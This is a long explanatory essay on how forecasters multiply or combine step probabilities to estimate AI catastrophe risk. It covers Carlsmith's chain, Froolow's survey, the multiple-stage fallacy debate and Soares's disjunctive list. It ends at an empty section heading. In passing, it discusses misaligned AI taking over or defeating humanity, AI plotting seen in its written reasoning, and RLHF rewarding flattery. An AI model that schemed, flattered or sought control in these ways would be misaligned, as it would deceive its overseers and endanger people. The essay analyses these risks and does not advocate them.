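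The error can also go the other way. For Ann and Ben alone, the median for each step is 50%, which gives the 25% seen earlier.

The chain rule applies to the probabilities of a single person. If the median for one step comes from Ann and the median for the next from Ben, their product may describe a chain of beliefs that nobody holds. The two calculations are sure to agree if the forecasters rank in the same order at every step, because the same person then gives every median. For the superforecasters, 1% better summarizes what they believed about the whole chain. Some of them may also have given overall answers that did not match their own steps, which would add to the difference.

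They also answered a less restrictive question. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of roughly 2.4% (0.40 × 0.06), though this figure is also a product of medians. Some of the increase probably comes from the later deadline, and some from not requiring all six premises to hold.

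### Ranges instead of single numbers

Carlsmith was not sure of any of his numbers. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by a health economist who writes under the name Froolow, is about this uncertainty. He entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a foundation that wanted arguments that might change its mind about AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is invented, and said that an estimate as low as 3% would change its direction. Froolow looked for numerical models of AI risk, but found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that put different probabilities on its premises.

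He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed AGI had been invented and included an extra step to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose. The average answers for the six steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. When he asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

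Froolow then ran a simulation with 5,000 rounds. Each round picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together, so a single result could combine answers from six different people. He borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has not seen any aliens.

About half of the simulated chains gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. To summarise them in one number, Froolow took the geometric mean of the odds (he averaged the log-odds and converted the result back to a probability), which gave his headline figure of 1.6%. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people who worry about AI had been overestimating it.

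His explanation is that a high probability in a chain can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the result unchanged.

### The dispute over the mean

A chain of two steps shows what is right about this argument and what is wrong with it. Suppose each step has a probability of either 3% or 33%, and a forecaster considers the two values equally likely. There are four equally likely combinations:

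| One step | The other step | Both |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 0.09% |
| 3% | 33% | 0.99% |
| 33% | 3% | 0.99% |
| 33% | 33% | 10.89% |

Three of the four combinations give a risk below 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds is also about 1%. But the arithmetic mean is 3.24%, mostly because one combination gives 10.89%. The forecaster's probability that both steps happen is the arithmetic mean, because she has to weight each combination by how likely she thinks it is.

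Readers made the same objection to Froolow's headline, using his own results. His simulation gave a 7.6% chance of a risk above 35%. Even if the risk were zero in every other case, the overall probability would be at least

0.076 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7%,

which is already more than 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all his simulated chains was in fact 9.65%.

This mean has a simple relation to the means of the steps. Suppose the probability of one step could be a₁, a₂ and so on, with chances p₁, p₂ and so on, and the probability of the next could be b₁, b₂ and so on, with chances q₁, q₂ and so on. If the two are independent, the combination of aᵢ and bⱼ has the chance pᵢqⱼ. The mean of the product is therefore

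Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢqⱼaᵢbⱼ = (Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ) × (Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ),

which is the mean for one step times the mean for the other. To add another step, treat the product so far as a single step and repeat the argument. In the example, both means are 18%, and 0.18 × 0.18 = 3.24%.

So being unsure about each step does not by itself lower the overall probability. A forecaster who says 18% because she is torn between 3% and 33% has already taken her uncertainty into account, and she can multiply as usual. In Froolow's survey, likewise, the arithmetic means of the answers for each step multiply to 9.74%, almost exactly the 9.65% from 5,000 rounds of simulation. The small difference comes partly from missing answers.

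Froolow replied that his respondents had given single numbers without allowing for their uncertainty, and that when the steps are multiplied, low values reduce the result more than high values can raise it. This would be a problem if respondents had reported the value they thought most likely instead of their mean. But their means could be higher or lower than the numbers they gave, so this isn't a general reason to lower the estimate.

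### When the steps go together

The proof assumes that the steps are independent in the sense that learning the right probability for one would not change the forecaster's view of the others. This is rarely quite true. If alignment turns out to be harder than expected, trillion-dollar accidents probably become more likely too, and so does the failure of attempts to contain them. For any two uncertain quantities,

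mean of the product = product of the means + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together and low together. In a longer chain, the mean goes up whenever the next step tends to be high in the cases where the product so far is high.

Suppose that in the two-step example a single unknown fact decides both probabilities, so that they are either both 3% or both 33%. The overall probability is then halfway between 0.09% and 10.89%, or 5.49%. If instead one probability were 33% whenever the other was 3%, the overall probability would be 0.99%.

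With six steps, the effect can be large. If one respondent gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%, their own chains come to one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Froolow's simulation would pick one of their two answers at random for each step, and the mean of its chains would be 0.545⁶, or 2.6%.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". When readers pressed him on this, Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers together. The arithmetic mean of these products was about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% for the mixed chains. Missing answers may account for some of the difference, but the likeliest reason for most of it is that some people are consistently more worried than others. Here, then, are seven summaries of one survey:

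| Method | Risk of catastrophe if AGI is invented |
|---|---|
| Ask for the overall risk directly and average the answers | 23.2% |
| Average the log-odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's steps, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Take the arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Mix answers at random, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply each person's steps, then average the log-odds | 2.3% |
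| Mix answers at random, then average the log-odds | 1.6% |

The highest figure is about 14 times the lowest, although both come from the same 42 people's opinions. The low figures are also sensitive to a few respondents. After Froolow removed extreme answers, including the lowest tenth for each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to around 7%.

### Which summary a decision needs

Someone deciding whether to take a bet needs the arithmetic mean. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two biased coins to toss next, one with a 1% chance of heads and the other with a 49% chance. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 9%. A stranger offers $80 if the second toss comes up heads and asks for $20 if it comes up tails. At 25%, the bet is worth

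0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5.

At 9%, the bet would seem to lose $11 on average, so a gambler who trusted that figure would refuse it. But if the whole procedure were repeated a thousand times, with both tosses each time, a gambler who always accepted would win about $5,000 in total.

The arithmetic mean also does better on the Brier score, where lower is better. Before the first toss, its forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.188, compared with 0.213 for a forecast of 9%.

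This matters for the Future Fund's contest because the fund had said its probabilities were odds at which it would be willing to bet either way. On those terms, the survey supports something like 9.65%, or 17.3% for someone who keeps each person's answers together and thinks all the respondents are equally likely to be right. An estimate below 3% would have changed the fund's direction, but both of these are higher. Froolow accepted that the arithmetic mean was right for coins, but he still leaned slightly towards the geometric mean for his survey because some forecasters prefer it for combining different people's estimates. He cared more about the full range of results than about any average.

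The range can matter. Froolow compares the problem to buying a house in a neighbourhood where one bad electrician did some of the wiring. A house he worked on has a 50% chance of catching fire in a given year, and any other house has a 1% chance. If there is an 18% chance that he worked on this one, the risk of a fire this year is about 10%. A year's insurance should cost the same as for a house with a known risk of 10%. But the new owner should find out who did the wiring, because then she can either replace it or stop worrying.

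For AI, this reasoning works only if the range reflects facts that someone could discover, as it does for the house. The survey doesn't show that. One respondent might think that humanity's survival is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Another might think that alignment is either easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly hopeless, with a 99% risk, and be unable to tell which. Both would answer 50%, so they would look the same in a simulation. Half of Froolow's simulated chains fall below 3%, but the spread in his results comes from differences between people, so this does not mean there is an even chance that the true risk is that low.

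### Changing the structure of the chain

Froolow's follow-up essay, written for a later Open Philanthropy contest, kept the step probabilities but changed the model. A chain like Carlsmith's doesn't account for when events outside it happen. For example, if researchers solve alignment before a dangerous AI has gone through all the steps, the catastrophe doesn't happen.

The new model simulates which comes first: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government. Froolow kept the probability of each step fixed at the survey's mean, so that only the change in structure could affect the result. He drew the dates at random from his respondents' answers, ran the model thousands of times and counted how often each outcome came first. The risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to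 6.7%.

The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. About a fifth of them expected the solution first. Modeling the two dates as a race gives their answers some weight, whereas a model that used only the medians would always have the solution arrive a few years too late.

The reduction overstates how much safer humanity would be, because some of the probability moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the whole risk, which is probably too simple.

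Other changes to the structure could raise the estimate. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* points out that the original chain assumes only one AGI will ever exist. If people contain one dangerous system and then have to contain another, going through the six steps once will understate the risk.

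## The multiple-stage fallacy and the replies to it

In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He argued that Trump's campaign faced "six stages of doom" (a phrase recalled in New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, 2016). The stages were an early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the collection of delegates, and the endgame at the convention. Silver thought Trump had at most a 50% chance of surviving each stage, which made his chance of surviving all six at most 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

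By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the stages. Two more at 50% each would have left him with a 25% chance, but bettors on prediction markets put it at about 74%. Yudkowsky thought this was a clear case of a mistake he had seen in many arguments, and named it the multiple-stage fallacy. He granted that a low number in August might have been reasonable, but objected to the reasoning, which implied 25% in March.

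Silver had moved away from his stages before anyone voted. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his later estimates of 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% or 13% in early January. Iowa did not vote until February, so at least four stages remained in January, and giving each a 50% chance would have implied at most 6%.

After Trump won the nomination, Silver admitted that no statistical model lay behind these estimates. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Wang (2016) argued in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* that the data had long pointed towards Trump and that Silver had gone beyond them. Both men blame the forecast's inputs, and neither gives a reason to distrust multiplying probabilities. The nomination is useful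 evidence, since it favours a forecaster who said 12% over one who said 2% by a factor of six, but a single result can't settle whether the method is sound.

Yudkowsky argues that people who multiply the probabilities of stages condition too little on the earlier stages, forget that an outcome can happen without every stage on the list, and avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

### Conditioning too little

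To use the chain rule, a forecaster has to estimate the probability of each stage assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead estimated whether Trump, as he seemed in August, could collect enough delegates. But a candidate who reaches the delegate stage has already won primaries, so he is probably stronger than he seemed in August.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a plan has three steps, and one hidden fact affects all of them. In half of the possible worlds each step has a 90% chance of success, and in the other half each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these averages gives 12.5%. The true answer is

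½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

The chain rule gives the same result if the forecaster conditions each step on the success of the earlier ones. The first step has a 50% chance. If it succeeds, the odds are 9 to 1 that this is one of the favourable worlds, so the second step has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After two successes the odds are 81 to 1, and the third step has a chance of 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives 36.5%.

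With six steps instead of three, the correct probability of completing them all is 26.6%, while multiplying the average probabilities gives Silver's 1.6%. Once four steps have succeeded, the chance of completing the last two is 81%, which is much closer to the markets' 74% than to the 25% from multiplying the averages.

But the same model can also be used to defend Silver's 2%. Suppose that only 4% of the worlds were favourable to Trump. The correct conditional probabilities for the six stages would then be about 13%, 32%, 72%, 87%, 90% and 90%, which multiply to 2.1%. After passing the first four stages, Trump would have had an 81% chance of passing the last two. So a forecaster could have been right to say 2% in August and 81% in March. On this reading, Silver's error was to spread his doubt evenly over six stages when most of it belonged in the first two.

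Yudkowsky adds that people who know they should condition still don't do it enough, because an imagined surprise moves them less than a real one. This is partly because the surprise may support a view of the world that the forecaster doesn't share and may not understand. Suppose a sceptic gives each stage a 50% chance, a rival gives each one 90%, and the sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival is right. She should give the first stage 58%. Each success is 1.8 times as likely on the rival's view as on her own, so after four successes the odds that the rival is right rise from 1:4 to about 2.6:1. She should then give the fifth stage 79%, even if she still has no idea what the rival knows.

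Forecasters of AI risk are often sceptics estimating the steps of an argument that other people believe. If someone builds powerful AI systems, the systems turn out to be misaligned, and developers deploy them anyway, the people who were worried will have made several correct predictions. A sceptic who imagines all this happening should trust those people's next prediction more than she does today. This is hard because she has to imagine being wrong about AI in general, not only about separate facts. For instance, someone who expects technology to advance smoothly will probably doubt both that alignment is very hard and that AI could take over quickly. If she learned that alignment is very hard, she should also become less confident that a quick takeover is unlikely.

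### Missing routes and middling numbers

If an outcome can happen without one of the listed stages, the product of the stages is only a lower bound. For example, a traveller might have a 60% chance of catching her train and, if she does, a 70% chance of catching the bus that meets it. Multiplying gives a 42% chance of arriving on time. But if a taxi would get her there half the time when the train or the bus fails, her real chance is

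0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 71%.

Yudkowsky did not think this error had mattered much in Silver's forecast. It may not matter much in Carlsmith's either, since Carlsmith put the missing routes at only a percentage point or two. More general stages leave fewer routes that bypass them, but even a general premise can have exceptions. For example, humanity might lose control to a large number of AI systems that each do what their owner wants, even if none of them is misaligned.

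The remaining error is excessive caution about each step. Suppose ten steps each have a true conditional probability of 95%, so the outcome has a 60% chance. A forecaster who is uncomfortable going above 80%, and so gives each step 80%, will arrive at 11%. With twenty steps, the true figure would be 36% and hers would be about 1%.

Splitting a step into smaller ones should not change the overall probability. If a step with an 80% chance is split into two equally likely parts, each part must have a chance of about 89%. Someone who gives each part 80% lowers the total to 64% without learning anything. This is why Yudkowsky warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. He thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this mistake. In March 2016, the market price implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and then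 an 80% chance that he would win the convention, but anyone who gave those numbers without a market to point to would have sounded reckless.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that people are usually too confident, not too hesitant. But a forecaster who is too hesitant about every step will be far too confident that the outcome won't happen. If she knows nothing about any of ten required steps, she might give each a 50% chance, multiply them, and end up 99.9% sure that it won't.

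### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman had listed about thirty things that could go wrong, and Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had conditioned every estimate on the earlier problems not happening. For instance, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics company would go out of business given that society had not collapsed. He had explained this in a footnote, which Yudkowsky may have missed. He had also looked for other ways cryonics could work and found none likely enough to matter. Doctors might revive the frozen body instead of scanning the brain and running it on a computer, but he gave this a chance of less than 0.1% because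 the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic. He was not a motivated sceptic either, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

He did accept some of the criticism. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he corrected in a later version. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine several surprising successes and grasp what they would mean, and he called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

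A commenter on Yudkowsky's post applied this to cryonics. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to the point of revival. If it did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Other people would then be working on revival too, and nine of the ten remaining problems would be less likely than Kaufman had estimated. Even someone who tries to adjust each of thirty estimates for possibilities like this will find it very difficult.

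Kaufman wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy, and he offered one where it works. Online businesses estimate how many people will buy a product by multiplying the share who click on an advertisement, the share of those who sign up, and the share of those who pay. He says this does much better than guessing the final figure directly. But businesses can measure each share among the people who completed the previous step. People who sign up are more interested than the average visitor, and the measured share of them who pay already reflects that. Forecasters can't measure how often misaligned AI systems go on to take over, so they have to imagine that the earlier stages have happened and estimate the probability from there.

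A comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that produced the first superforecasters, who remembered its top forecasters multiplying stages "all the time". This is one person's memory, reported secondhand, and it concerns questions that resolved fairly soon. Still, it suggests that forecasters can multiply stages and be accurate, which would be surprising if the method were always misleading.

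### A theorem with bad inputs

Some defenders joke about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. The chain rule is a theorem, so a wrong estimate always comes from wrong inputs or from treating the product as the probability of something else. Conditioning too little and avoiding extreme numbers both produce wrong inputs. Forgetting a route to the outcome leads to the second error, because the product is the probability that all the stages happen, and the outcome can happen without all of them.

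Multiplying probabilities can still produce a high estimate. Nate Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report and also worried that its structure could lead to the multiple-stage fallacy. His own estimate had fewer steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

The name "fallacy" can therefore be unhelpful, because it lets a critic dismiss a list of stages without saying which number is wrong, as several readers of Yudkowsky's post complained. But he also had a point about the method, since a long list requires many conditional judgments that people find hard, and the mistakes he describes mostly make the product too low. If a forecaster's errors were as likely to be too high as too low, a long chain would be unreliable but not biased.

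### Five stages in a book review

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He listed five things that could prevent disaster and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

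| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

He used "ordinary training" to mean reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's answers and developers train it to give answers like the ones people prefer.

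He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy. He agreed that someone can make almost anything look improbable with enough stages and "faux modesty" about each, but said people also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they forget to multiply the probabilities of everything an argument requires. He had explicitly conditioned on the earlier safeguards failing. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because a candidate who survives three stages will very probably survive the rest, whereas even if AI were misaligned and there were no near misses, it would not be certain that everyone dies.

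Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied that forecasters can say they have conditioned on earlier stages without having done so. His best evidence is the list of reasons that Bentham's Bulldog gave for the third row of the table. One reason was that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, but the third row applies only if RLHF has already failed to make AI safe. A forecaster who properly imagined that failure would also be less hopeful about training systems in more environments. Other items on the list, such as reading the written reasoning that an AI produces before it answers, might reveal that a system was plotting but not how to fix it. If the discovery frightened people into stopping, that would belong in the fourth row.

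This is an objection to an input, but the method makes this kind of input easy to get wrong. Harms asks why the two rows about alignment are separate. Merging them would give a 91% chance of solving alignment one way or another (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91) and leave the final risk at 2.6%. However, it is easier to give two estimates of 70% than a single estimate of 91%. If Bentham's Bulldog had given the merged row 70%, his final risk would have been 8.6%.

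Harms later added a note accepting that much of his criticism of the second row might fail, because a reader had pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog probably used "RLHF" as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods in general. But if the second row covers more methods, fewer are left for the third, which makes the third row's 70% harder to defend.

He also objected to a remark that, taking "the outside view on each step", many steps are uncertain. An outside view is an estimate from how similar cases have gone, and Harms thinks it makes little sense once someone has assumed several conditions in a detailed story, because there are no similar cases. He also gives an example in which the same reluctance to use extreme numbers makes the risk look too high. Someone could split the next hundred years into single years, decide that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence feels about right for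 each, and conclude that humanity has a 63% chance of dying out.

Harms argues that the list leaves out some routes to catastrophe. People could use an obedient AI to do something terrible, one rogue system could threaten humanity even if most were aligned, or people could gradually lose their influence to AI without any takeover. Better estimates for the five rows would not account for these. Bentham's Bulldog had counted some of this risk separately, with about an 8% chance of catastrophe from people using AI, so his total risk is closer to 10% than to the 2.6% he gets by multiplying the five rows.

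Most of the rest of Harms's essay is about AI rather than probability. He thinks no existing system is aligned, and that systems seem friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm. He expects RLHF to reward an AI for saying what people want to hear. Someone persuaded of this who gave both alignment rows 20% instead of 70% would get a risk of 18% from the same five stages. His doubts about the first row matter much less, because removing it would raise the risk only from 2.6% to 2.9%.

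So the table did help the two men find their disagreement, which is largely about whether anyone can align AI. It also made changes easy to follow. Bentham's Bulldog gave a 30% chance that AI would be unable to defeat humanity, then lowered it to 20% after learning that an AI model could probably run on a personal computer. That raised his total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

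Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use a longer chain in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour. They estimate when the technology will arrive, not how dangerous it will be, but many estimates of AI risk begin with a step like this.

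| Step by 2043, given the steps above | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
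| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they reject two of Yudkowsky's charges. They say their steps are general enough to cover the different routes to transformative AGI. They also say they conditioned each estimate on the earlier steps succeeding, and that several of their numbers would have been quite different otherwise. For example, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster if AI is succeeding.

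They don't answer the charge about middling numbers. Their ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%. That mean would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%. Sanders told a critic that it was "precisely our uncertainty about the future" that made the product so small. This is the weakest part of the defence, because uncertainty about ten steps is a poor reason for 99.6% confidence in the result.

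Readers raised other problems. One compared the essay's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average. For independent, symmetric quantities, that gives 1 in 32, but the correct answer is 1 in 2 because high values can make up for low ones. Likewise, very efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips. The reader partly withdrew the objection because the essay's cost estimates do allow for algorithms more efficient than the brain.

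Another reader thought the last five steps were inconsistent with the first five. If the first five have happened by 2043, then no war or pandemic can have prevented them. The estimates for the first five could describe a world without disruptions, but the estimate of the danger from an engineered pandemic assumes that AGI already exists. Sanders answered that AGI would come before transformative AGI, which would leave time for it to cause trouble. The dispute has little effect on the result, because even if the last five steps were certain, the product would rise only from 0.4% to 1.1%.

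One critic jokingly applied the method to the essay itself. He supposed that a good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first step of a six-step chain, an 80% chance for the second, and so on down to 50%, and concluded that the forecaster has an 8% chance of not underestimating any step. But underestimating one step doesn't necessarily make the product too low, because overestimating another can offset it.

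### The early steps in late 2026

The deadline is still 17 years away, so none of the ten steps has failed yet. None has clearly succeeded either, but the early ones look more likely than they did in 2023.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that researchers would find the necessary algorithms. They pointed to walking, driving and radiology, which AI had been slow to master. As of late 2026, AI agents complete many programming jobs that would take an expert a full day, and they do a growing share of AI research. They still fall short of doing nearly all valuable tasks, especially physical ones, but a 40% chance that researchers won't find the algorithms in another 17 years now seems high.

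Learning speed is harder to judge. A critic of the essay argued that developers can run thousands of copies of an AI at once and combine what they learn. Sanders answered that this works for Go, because a computer can simulate the game and score every move. But he said a self-driving car has to learn partly on real roads, where mistakes can do serious damage. Much of the progress since then has been in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so it doesn't show who is right about physical work.

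The estimate for running costs, 16%, was the lowest of the ten, and later developments have probably undermined it the most. The essay's condition for this step was that better software and hardware together beat the cost efficiency of 2023, or the efficiency of the human brain, by a factor of at least 100,000. Yet businesses already use AI agents for skilled work at ordinary prices. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an analysis in which Anders Cairns Woodruff argues that AI's improvement has not come from making it less affordable. The estimate looks too low, though the remaining tasks may need far more computation than the ones AI can do now.

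On chips and power, 80,000 Hours also cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year and more than 100 in four years. Some of the growth comes from better chips rather than more of them, and it could slow when power or money runs short.

If a reader gives the first two steps 95% each, raises the steps on costs and chips to 80%, and leaves the rest unchanged, the product rises from 0.4% to 13%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had said that reaching even 10% seemed to require unreasonably high probabilities. They may also have underestimated how closely the steps are connected, since an AI that can do research could help design cheaper chips and better robots.

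### Multiplied and direct estimates

A forecaster can check her own work for these errors by estimating the outcome directly and comparing that estimate with the product of her stage probabilities. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave both kinds of estimate, and the median for one kind was five times the median for the other. That gap does not show that any individual forecaster's two estimates disagreed.

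Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the product of their estimates was much lower than the number they would otherwise have intuited, and they decided to trust the product. Kaufman also trusted the product after two friends had nearly convinced him that cryonics would work.

A consistent forecaster's product equals her direct estimate once she has added any missing routes, so if the two still differ, at least one is wrong. The comparison does not show which to change. The direct estimate may be little more than a feeling, and the product may contain ten small errors in the same direction. But she can work backwards. If her instinctive estimate is 10% for transformative AGI by 2043, and she accepts the essay's ten steps, their probabilities need to average 79%. She can then look for the steps she would rate lower than that.

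## Counting the routes to catastrophe and the conditions for survival

A forecaster who thinks that catastrophe could come about in several separate ways needs a different calculation from Carlsmith's. Disjunctive decomposition splits an outcome into routes, any one of which is enough, and asks how likely it is that at least one occurs. If the routes are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

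P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Suppose a cellar floods if a pipe bursts, the pump fails or the river rises, and the chances of these this year are 10%, 20% and 30%. If the three are independent, the cellar stays dry with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%, so it floods with a probability of 49.6%. Adding the three chances gives 60%, which is too high because it counts a year with two mishaps twice. Even if the mishaps are not independent, the chance of a flood is at least 30%, the largest of the three chances, and at most 60%, their sum.

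The multiplication gives the chance of a dry cellar because staying dry requires three things to go right. So an account in which survival has many conditions is the same as one in which catastrophe has many routes. Teshi called this style "default-failure".

The words "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" are easy to misread, because an argument that is conjunctive about catastrophe is disjunctive about survival. When catastrophe requires six steps, humanity survives if any one of them fails. Someone who gives each of six items an independent 50% chance will put the chance of catastrophe at about 2% if it requires all six, and about 98% if any one is enough.

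| What catastrophe requires | What survival requires | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| All six things go wrong | At least one goes right | 1.6% |
| At least one thing goes wrong | All six go right | 98.4% |

### Soares's list

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance that misaligned AI brings ruin "in our lifetimes" above 90%. People had told him they couldn't understand how he was so sure that humanity would hit "the narrow target of catastrophe". He answered that survival is the narrow target, and sorted its requirements into three groups.

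One group of conditions concerns the state of the world. There has to be some way of using early AGI to stop anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading developer has to know about it and accept it. That developer also needs governments not to get in the way, and it needs enough time, which probably means it is years ahead of its rivals or all of them are unusually cautious.

Another group concerns alignment research. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.

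The remaining conditions concern the organisation that builds AGI. Its managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, its staff must recognise warning signs, and the team must not split up or leak the technology.

Soares left misuse out of his estimate because he was fairly optimistic about it if everything else went right. He also admitted that some conditions can make up for others. For instance, a very good technical solution might save a badly run team.

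He expected readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and he agreed that his conditions are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the rest. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances, and "no amount of listing out more problems" can push it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

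To illustrate this floor, suppose there is an 8% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every condition, and that otherwise it has a 20% chance of meeting each one. The overall chance of meeting any one condition is then 26.4%.

| Conditions on the list | Product of the separate chances | Correct chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 8.0% |

The estimate depends almost entirely on the 8%, not on the length of the list. Someone who gave humanity a 30% chance of being that competent could accept every item on Soares's list and still put the risk no higher than 70%. His main evidence for a low number is the US response to COVID, when the government banned private testing and warned people not to use protective equipment. One critic answered that the defence department would probably be in charge of responding to a threat from AGI and seems far more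 competent.

Soares mentions another floor, the chance that humanity avoids the alignment problem altogether, perhaps by copying human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. He doesn't think this is likely enough to bring the risk below 90%.

### The missing premise

A commenter on the essay noticed that Soares never lists the assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, though his conclusion depends on it being almost certain. The commenter also pointed out that a misaligned AI might do things people don't want without killing everyone.

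If the list implies a 95% chance that someone will deploy a misaligned AGI, and such a system has a 50% chance of winning, the risk is 47.5%. Omitting the second probability also affects the structure of the argument, because if people can defeat a rogue AI, they can survive without meeting all of Soares's conditions.

Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is poor. Evolution never selected people for scientific ability, and nobody can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. The program AlphaGo Zero needed about 72 hours of practice against itself to surpass 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go. These are good reasons to expect AI to think much better than people do, but weaker reasons to expect that it could defeat people who start out controlling the power stations and the armies.

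Another reader objected that the essay mostly states what Soares thinks has to happen without showing why. Some of his conditions may also be easy to meet. *AI doom is not only disjunctive*, a reply to the essay, gives a probability above 95% that a workable way of using AGI exists if the other conditions hold. It treats another condition, that alignment researchers work closely with AGI developers, as basically met already. Even a fairly long list leaves survival likely if humanity is almost certain to meet each condition. For example, ten independent conditions with a 99% chance each leave about a 90% chance of survival.

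Soares called his list a toy model, and he wrote it to explain the structure of his view to people who had misunderstood it. It explains his view well, but it gives someone who doubts the conditions little reason to accept them.

### Complaints about Carlsmith's structure

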